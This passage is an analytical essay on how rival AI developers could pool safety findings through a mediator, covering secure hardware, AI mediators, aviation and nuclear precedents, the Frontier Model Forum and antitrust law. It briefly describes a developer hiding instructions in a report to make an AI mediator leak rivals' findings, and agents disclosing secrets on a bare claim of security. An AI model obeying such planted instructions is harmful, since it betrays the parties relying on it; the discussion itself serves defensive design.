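Every remedy replaces trust in the mediator with trust in something else.

| Remedy | What developers must trust instead | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Several bodies that compute jointly | That only a few of them are corrupt, hacked or under the same court | Nobody can read a report in order to test it |
| Secure hardware running published code | The chip's maker, whoever has physical access to it, and the code | Attackers forge the proof that the right code is running |
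| An AI model inside secure hardware | All of that, and the model's training | A report manipulates the model, or its maker has biased it |
| A public body | The law and the government's restraint | Officials use the reports against those who sent them |

In the first remedy, the developers send shares of their reports to outside organizations, such as a university, an auditor and two research institutes, which run the multiparty computation in their place. The computation can tolerate one dishonest organization out of four, or two out of seven, even without cryptography. Developers can hire as many organizations as they need, even though they can't add more developers to their industry. Unlike developers, these organizations also have no use for the findings.

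Suppose each body has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, so a single mediator has a 5 percent chance of leaking. With four bodies, an attacker needs to compromise two, and the probability of a leak falls to 1.4 percent. With seven, the attacker needs three, and it falls to 0.4 percent. These figures assume that the bodies fail independently. If all seven run the same software or answer to the same court, one software flaw or court order can expose every share.

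Employees of these bodies never read the findings, so they can't take any with them when they leave. They also can't test a reported attack or notice that it doesn't work.

### Secure hardware and NDAI agreements

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. It can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. Developers could publish the mediator's code and check that the attestation matches it before sending their findings.

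*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this hardware to an old problem in selling ideas. An investor won't pay for an invention without knowing what it is, but an investor who knows can take it without paying. The name combines AI with NDA (non-disclosure agreement). The paper's arrangement has three steps.

1. The inventor and the investor each hand the negotiation to an AI agent inside the hardware. The investor gives its agent a budget.
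2. The inventor's agent reveals the invention to the investor's agent, and the two bargain over a price.
3. If both accept, the hardware releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, it deletes everything.

Let ω be the value of the invention with investment, and $\alpha_0\omega$ its value to an inventor who develops it alone. Without the hardware, the inventor reveals nothing and there is no sale. With sufficiently secure hardware and agents that serve their owners faithfully, the only equilibrium outcome is full disclosure and a sale at the price

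$$\frac{1+\alpha_0}{2}\,\omega.$$

If the invention is worth 100 with investment and 40 without, the inventor gets 70 instead of 40 and the investor gets 30 instead of nothing. Mistakes by the agents reduce these gains, but the budget limits overpayment and the inventor's agent can reject offers that are too low.

How secure is sufficient depends on what the secret is worth. Stephenson and colleagues split it among several hardware providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. Each provider's breach has a probability p of being noticed, and each colluder pays a penalty C if anyone notices. Stealing doesn't pay as long as

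$$\omega \le k\,\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{(1-p)^k}\,C.$$

The paper misprints the comparison that leads to this formula. With a 20 percent chance of detection and a penalty of $10 million, one provider can safely hold a secret worth up to $2.5 million. The limit rises to about $29 million if three providers would have to collude, and to about $103 million if five would. An inventor with a more valuable secret reveals only as much of it as the hardware can protect.

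A flaw that affects every major AI model could be worth more than that to a criminal group, and a foreign intelligence service would hardly worry about the penalty. The formula also treats the providers' breaches as independent, but only a handful of companies make such processors.

Researchers have broken this kind of hardware repeatedly. In 2018 the Foreshadow attack extracted the keys that Intel's processors used to sign their attestations, and in 2025 the TEE.fail attack did the same on newer Intel servers, using a device attached to the memory. Anyone with these keys can falsely attest that the published code is running. The later attack requires physical access, so security depends partly on who houses the computer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run much of the world's cloud computing and also develop AI, so the obvious hosts are potential members of the exchange.

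Even a genuine attestation only identifies the program. It doesn't show that the program is free of errors or that the reports fed into it are true.

*NDAI Agreements* models a sale between two parties, so its result doesn't carry over directly to a pool with six contributors and no prices. Its deletion step would still be useful, because if one report is missing at the deadline, the hardware can erase the other five, leaving nothing for a later intruder or court to find. But the hardware can't control what recipients do with the findings after releasing them. Even the bare result reveals some information. As Stephenson and colleagues note, the news that the Manhattan Project had achieved a controlled chain reaction would have helped rival programmes even without any technical details. The same is true of a message that some developer's model has acquired a dangerous capability.

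### An AI model as mediator

Ordinary code can count reports and enforce a release rule, but it can't easily tell whether two reports describe the same flaw, or write a warning that doesn't reveal how to exploit it. An AI model could do both. It could also run the reported attack inside secure hardware and then lose all memory of it, which no human expert can do.

The theorems assume that players know the mediator's rule. An attestation can prove which model is running, but nobody can work out in advance how that model will respond to every report. A developer could hide instructions in its report that make the model reveal other developers' findings. The companies that build the most capable models would also be members of the exchange, so one of them may have trained the mediator. This is the problem of the favoured funder again, but harder to detect. The developers could require models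 from several companies to agree before releasing anything, but then any one of those companies might be able to block a warning.

If developers also let AI agents decide what to report, those agents have to recognise a trustworthy mediator. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested this with ten models from six companies. Each model acted for an inventor and answered an investor's question about one of ten inventions. Another model scored how much the answer gave away, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The averages over 2,000 runs were as follows:

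| What the inventor's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in secure hardware | 0.30 |
| It is in secure hardware | 0.45 |
| It is in secure hardware, and the attestation passes | 0.47 |
| It is in secure hardware, but the attestation fails | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less when the attestation failed. When it passed, seven disclosed more than they had on a bare claim of security, and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by about 71 percent. The bare claim raised average disclosure by almost half, so an impostor could obtain more findings just by claiming to be secure.

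The experiment used no real secure hardware, and Bottazzi and Park treat disclosure as a sign of confidence in such hardware, which may not hold for every model. Newer models may also do better. Still, an earlier test points the same way. AI players of the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under NDAI rules than when they could not.

### Aviation: NASA and MITRE

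A public body can have legal protection for its files and no commercial interest in them, but it belongs to the same government that punishes violations. The United States faced this problem in aviation fifty years ago.

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

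The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, and asked NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA as saying that its own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". To protect the system's independence, NASA pays for its director (NASA, 2016).

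The reports come from individuals, mainly pilots, cabin crew, controllers and mechanics. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, analysts may telephone a reporter with questions. They then remove everything that identifies the person, return a slip as proof of the report, and destroy the original. The FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for people who report their own violation within ten days. The violation must be inadvertent, involve no crime or accident, and be the first the FAA has found against that person in five years.

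This waiver works like the reward for genuine reports in the six-developer example, except that nobody has to fund it. A regulator could offer AI developers a similar waiver, but it would attract reports only from those that had done something the regulator could forgive.

Destroying the original reports also protects against intruders, departing staff and courts, since soon there is nothing left to take. But a mediator that no longer knows who sent a report can't expel the sender if the report turns out to be false.

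NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. NASA says its reporting system has never revealed a reporter's identity. It also says the number of accidents the system has prevented is unknowable.

Airlines share data through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry launched in 2007. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, operates it. Airlines submit flight-recorder data and their employees' safety reports. Each airline still owns its data, no other member can open it, and the rules forbid using it for punishment. Members can compare their figures with an anonymous industry average.

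Seven airlines joined ASIAS at the start, and over 220 operators of all kinds take part today. ASIAS says its analysis led to a new approach path at Denver's airport in 2022, designed to reduce the risk of collisions. The best-known statistic in its history, an 83 percent fall in the rate of fatal airline accidents, describes a fall that happened before ASIAS began, so it isn't evidence that the program works.

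On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026), who chairs the US National Transportation Safety Board, testifies that a lot of data had pointed to the danger. Surveillance records showed aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport coming within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 390 times a month. ASIAS had access to these records but didn't actively monitor them, and few others could see them. The airline took part in ASIAS but didn't have this information, and the army didn't take part.

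Helicopter operators were also largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners. One of them changed its procedures as soon as it found out. Price (2026) reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that, after the accident, ASIAS's first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones. There was no standard definition of an encounter that was too close.

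The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to the data and a duty to manage safety risks, but it missed this one. The failure involved no leak or dishonest airline. The FAA also required yearly reviews of helicopter routes, but Homendy reports no evidence that anyone carried them out at this airport. The FAA had no established process for telling operators that they had been involved in a close call. A mediator for AI findings would need such a process for telling developers when their products cause trouble for others. It would also need someone to check that it analyses the data it collects.

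### Nuclear power and finance

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). INPO collects operating data and passes on the lessons. It also inspects plants, which the aviation systems don't do. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power* describes two-week visits to each plant every two years, by teams that include staff from other plants. Competitors therefore see much of each other's operations.

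Ellis, a former head of INPO, says it works partly because of confidentiality, numerical grades, industry pressure and insurance rates. In Claims Journal (2010), a utility executive describes chief executives' peers challenging them about their results. Higher premiums and embarrassment in front of peers punish a careless company without cutting it off from safety warnings.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and found that it led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is the closest thing to a measured effect in any of these industries, though it concerns reliability more than accidents. INPO says that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so members have a commercial reason to listen to it.

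Devanney, a critic, argues that the big utilities control INPO and don't welcome new competitors. If so, INPO has the same weakness as a mediator that favours its funders. Its success may also weaken the public regulator, whose chair has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans that include fewer inspections.

In finance, thousands of banks, insurers and other firms exchange warnings about cyberattacks through FS-ISAC, a non-profit founded in 1999. Members can report anonymously, and colour codes show how widely recipients may share a warning. The codes depend on recipients respecting them, much like a promise not to leak the pool. FS-ISAC's effect is as hard to measure as that of NASA's system, since nobody can count the attacks that its warnings stopped.

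### How AI development differs

An airline gains little over its rivals from reading about their near misses, and a bank loses little by revealing the address of a server that criminals used to attack it. In the six-developer example, this means a much smaller loss c for each rival that obtains a finding. If c were 0.1, a ten-round expulsion would deter a pair of cheats even if the mediator caught them only once in 580 attempts, compared with once in 40 when c is 1. The older systems show that competitors will share information when revealing it loses them little. They provide much less evidence about capability results, or about flaws that a rival could exploit.

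Regulators in aviation and nuclear power can also check many of the facts for themselves. Near Washington, pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters, while surveillance records showed hundreds of encounters a month. Many of those encounters were probably harmless, but the records existed whether or not anyone reported them. No comparable independent record exists of what an AI developer finds in its own tests.

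INPO has had trouble recruiting the nuclear companies that most resemble AI developers. These are startups, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, that are racing to build new kinds of reactor. Of the nine companies in a government pilot programme that aimed to have reactors running by July 2026, Camacho found only one in INPO's programme for suppliers. Another hoped to join, and an adviser to a third said it was too early to commit. INPO warns that an accident at any of them could damage the whole industry, but so far that shared risk has not persuaded most of them to join.

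## How close do existing arrangements between AI developers come to the model?

Leading AI developers already exchange some findings through the Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about risks in their most advanced models. Several of them made further arrangements in 2026. They have published little about the details that matter most in the theory, such as who receives what information and what happens to a member that cheats.

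### The Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information.

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them. Members can share what they know about possible attackers and their methods.
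- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum says its members may use what they receive only for nine purposes, including detecting threats, testing models and repairing a company's own weaknesses, all for safety and security. In the six-developer example, such limits would lower c, the loss a developer suffers when a rival obtains its finding. But the limits are hard to enforce. Engineers can limit their use of a jailbreak to fixing their own model, but managers who learn that a rival's model can work autonomously for days can hardly ignore this when they plan research.

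The Frontier Model Forum appears to have six members. Its brief of May 2026 names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), named the same six to a committee of the US Congress in June, in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, and Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written after 23 July, also lists them. However, a copy of the Forum's home page from 9 August shows only the four founders. Amazon and Meta may have left, or the page may be incomplete or out of date.

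The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared information of all three kinds. Its examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In May the Forum reported concrete safety improvements at member companies, but didn't describe any.

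The Forum hasn't published how many findings members share or whether anyone checks that their reports are complete. It also hasn't said whether a member that contributes nothing still receives the others' findings, or what happens to a member that misuses them. Felstead (2025) noted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that few details were public, and later updates leave these questions open. Since the agreement is voluntary, a member that withholds a finding may not be breaking it.

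If members receive everything whether or not they contribute, the six-developer example predicts that nobody will share. The members do share, so either sharing does them little harm or they gain something else from it, such as a reputation for responsibility. Sharing a jailbreak may even benefit the company that found it, because a disaster at a rival could bring stricter regulation for everyone. If each rival's repair raised the discoverer's payoff by 0.2 instead of lowering it by 1, telling five rivals would add 1 to its payoff, and it would report the jailbreak even under the open rule. The examples from February fit this explanation, because none is a capability result that would show who is ahead.

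### Sharing evidence of distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A competitor that does this without permission can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors.

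The members seem to have been cautious. According to Just Security, Meserole testified that antitrust concerns had made it difficult for them even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that they hadn't discussed how to counter it.

Useful evidence includes suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of behaviour. Meserole pointed out that this evidence is scattered across many companies. It is a little like a secret split into shares, because a few odd accounts at one company may mean nothing until others report the same pattern. The companies also have a common interest here, since a copy of any one of their models competes with them all.

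That common interest doesn't make cooperation robust. Companies can delay distillation by offering a new model only to trusted customers at first. But Just Security notes that if several companies have comparable models, a Chinese developer needs access to just one of them. An agreement among three companies to restrict access would therefore not be 1-immune. One careless member could deprive the other two of the benefit, and they would still lose the customers they had turned away.

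### New arrangements in autumn 2026

By mid-September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been collaborating on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). The article cites Bloomberg's account of a briefing by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who compared the work to the way airlines cooperate on safety. The three companies have not made public what they tell each other.

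Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies based the plan on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine and expel its members, but the companies haven't said what powers the new body would have. A federal agency also supervises FINRA. The companies first wanted federal oversight for the new body too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

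On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed an accord at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In December the companies agreed on a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a review by independent board members. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

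Of these arrangements, only the Forum's agreement and the distillation work are known to pass information between rivals. The September collaboration probably does too. The accord checks companies one at a time. The Standards Authority could do either, depending on whether it passed incident reports on to other members.

The accord's auditors could still help an exchange of findings by checking whether a silent developer has something to report, which is hard to verify. Suppose each developer has a finding half the time, and an auditor has a 20 percent chance of exposing a concealed one. By the earlier formula, expelling offenders for more than five rounds would make concealment unprofitable. But the published commitments don't require anyone to tell the Forum what an auditor finds. Amazon and Microsoft also haven't signed the accord, so it gives the Forum no way to check on them.

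### How the arrangements fit the theory

The table compares the five arrangements with the assumptions of the theory. Entries in italics are inferences.

| | Forum agreement | Distillation sharing | September collaboration | Standards Authority (planned) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 founders | 6 |
| Information passes between rivals | Yes | Yes, on one subject | *Probably* | *Possibly* | No |
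| Likely coalitions | *Two or three members with financial ties or separate channels* | *Any pair* | *Any pair* | *The founders, against later members* | *A company and the auditor it pays* |
| Companies with unknown aims | *Plan for one, such as a hacked member* | *Even one would be a third of the group* | *Even one would be a third of the group* | *Depends on who joins* | *Matter little, since no company relies on another's report* |
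| Verification | Not public | Not public; *members can check reports against their own logs* | Not public | Certified auditors | External auditors and board committees |
| Punishment | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not yet set out | None known |
| Timing | Continuous, *without deadlines* | *Continuous, without deadlines* | Not public | Launch planned by early 2027 | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing |
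| Mediator | The Forum | The Forum | *None* | *The authority, if it relays reports* | None |

Which coalitions are likely depends partly on ownership. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested heavily in Anthropic. An investor may gain from a deviation that benefits a company it partly owns, even if its own business gains nothing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also have their separate collaboration. These ties suggest that the Forum should prepare for coalitions of three, though they are not evidence of collusion. In the six-developer example, three colluders gain as much per member as two, and three is the fewest that can deadlock a majority vote.

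The Forum may also be less of a mediator than it appears. In the theory, a mediator that only forwards messages adds nothing to what players can do by talking among themselves. If the Forum provides a secure channel and legal protection but doesn't decide who receives which finding, its six members are in effect playing the cheap-talk game. Without cryptography or a credible punishment, the general theorems would then guarantee resistance only to single deviators, even if every message arrived on time, and would guarantee nothing for the three companies in the September collaboration.

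### Developers outside the arrangements

The Forum has no startups or smaller companies as members, and SpaceXAI hasn't joined either. The Forum plans to try sharing information with some non-members, starting with other companies that build advanced models. This would help those companies and could make the exchange more resilient.

Suppose a seventh developer, X, has one finding and is not a member. All six members report, and the mediator releases the pool. A then gives X the other five members' findings in return for X's finding. A's payoff rises from 10 to 13, X gets 14, and the other five members drop to 9 each. The rule that nobody receives anything until all six have reported can't prevent this, because all six did report. The exchange can therefore withstand a coalition of five members but not one member with a partner outside. If X joined and contributed, A would have nothing to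 trade with it, and all seven would get 12.

Chinese developers are outside all of these arrangements, and the distillation work targets some of those developers. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has said China's Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Meserole testified that distillation had helped shrink the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. By December 2026, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public closed models, according to the researcher Sebastian Raschka.

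Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, so the Forum's members can't make such models safe by fixing their own products. Their precautions also give less time as their lead shrinks. American companies are unlikely to send capability results to competitors they accuse of copying their work. They would lose less by sharing a warning about a common flaw or a method for blocking requests about biological weapons, so an exchange with Chinese developers could start with that kind of information.

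A pause in development would need even wider participation. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic wants any pause to include well-resourced companies in several countries, each able to verify that the others have stopped.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output without considering the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

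Felstead thinks courts would probably allow most safety collaboration, including the sharing of incident reports. The legal risk grows if companies share commercially sensitive information, such as release dates, because this can help them avoid competing. Capability results may come close to being commercially sensitive, since they can reveal that a new model is nearly ready. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned AI companies about unlawful information sharing, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

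Legal uncertainty can discourage even lawful exchanges. In December 2024, the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can ask the agencies for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. Private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the agencies' opinion, and if they win, the companies may have to pay three times the damages.

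The features that make cooperation resilient also create legal risk. Felstead observes that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection would make a pause more effective, but would help prove that competitors had made an agreement.

The design matters too. Felstead compares four versions of a coordinated pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
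|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Companies sign separate contracts with one auditor, which tells all of them to pause similar work when one company's model fails a test | Intermediate |
| Contract | Companies promise each other to pause | High, as a limit on output |
| Legal duty | A law requires the pause | None |

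The mutual auditor is a mediator in the theory's sense, because it collects private information and tells companies what to do. Separate contracts don't remove the antitrust risk, since one company's failed test still limits what another can produce. Safety may not be an adequate defence, because the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

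Expelling a member that cheats carries a legal risk, because the remaining members would be jointly shutting out a competitor. ProMarket raises a similar concern about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected companies access to a powerful model to improve their security. A court might treat the project as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders, which can be illegal whatever the reason.

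Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. In game theory, such statements are cheap talk, meaning that making them carries no direct cost, but defending a lawsuit over them can be expensive even if the companies win.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Lehane said OpenAI considered collective safety more important than obtaining an exemption first. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later called the industry's efforts "moat-digging",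 meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the waiver request a ruse.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators. The question was about agreements to slow or coordinate releases, which are legally riskier than exchanges of findings. Guidance may also be politically easier. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that Ferguson opposed withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024.

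An article in Just Security argues that antitrust guidance is useful but insufficient, because it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. In cybersecurity, the agencies said in 2014 that antitrust law shouldn't stop companies from sharing threat information, but Congress still had to pass an exemption the next year. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a similar bill for AI in July 2026, which would protect both information sharing and coordinated delays. Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce specified risks, and they would have to notify the Justice Department before a delay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators tried in September to attach an exemption to a defense bill. People who advised Schiff and Banks wrote the Just Security article, so they are hardly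 neutral, but their point about private lawsuits is sound.

Guidance might be enough to reassure the companies' lawyers about a simple exchange of findings, but a mediator that expelled members or coordinated pauses would probably need legal protection.

### A coalition of all the members

Antitrust law also addresses the danger that all the members of an exchange will collude against the public. K-resilience protects members from coalitions of some of them, but it doesn't cover this danger because its definition counts only the members' payoffs.

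Suppose all six developers know of a flaw that endangers their customers, and fixing it costs each of them 4. A developer that fixes it also wins customers worth 2 from every rival that doesn't. Each developer is better off by 6 if it fixes the flaw, whatever the others do, so all six fix it and each loses 4. No coalition of up to four can gain by leaving the flaw alone. But if all six leave it, each saves 4 while their customers remain in danger.

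Competition would normally break up such a pact, because any developer could gain 6 by fixing the flaw. A mediator could hold the pact together by expelling any developer that did so from the exchange of findings. That developer would then lose the 10 it gets from each round of full sharing. The more valuable the exchange is to its members, the more effective the threat of expulsion is at keeping them quiet about a danger.

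Aumann's strong equilibrium doesn't solve this problem. It rules out the outcome in which everyone fixes the flaw, because all six would rather leave it unfixed. An arrangement that resists every coalition may be a stable cartel when its members' interests conflict with the public's.

Cartels have used trusted intermediaries. AC-Treuhand, a consultancy in Zurich, worked for European makers of organic peroxides, which are used to produce plastics. The companies had secretly agreed on prices and market shares. AC-Treuhand collected their sales figures and calculated how far each company had strayed from its agreed share. It also kept the cartel's original agreement in its safe and reimbursed travel costs so that the meetings left no trace in the companies' accounts.

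The European Commission fined AC-Treuhand a symbolic €1,000 in 2003. In 2009 it fined the firm a total of €348,000 for similar services to makers of heat stabilisers, another type of chemical used in plastics. AC-Treuhand objected that it didn't operate in the market where the cartel restricted competition, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2015. An intermediary can therefore break EU competition law without being a competitor.

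AC-Treuhand was a rather good mediator by the theory's standards. Its clients trusted it with private information, and it could tell them who was cheating. The Frontier Model Forum has a very different purpose. It limits sharing to safety and security, and says its procedures comply with antitrust law. But limits on subject matter wouldn't prevent the pact in the example, because the six developers are hiding a safety finding.

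The public would be better protected if an authority could see what the members know, but members might then share less. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will hold back if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), a White House task force told developers in October to report incidents, but they might not have to report a flaw that hasn't yet caused one.

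As a compromise, the mediator could send every unfixed finding to a public authority after a set period, such as 90 days, without naming the developer that reported it. Members would have time to repair the flaw, but they couldn't use the exchange to hide it indefinitely. They could still agree never to report it to the mediator, but they would have to enforce that agreement without the mediator's help.
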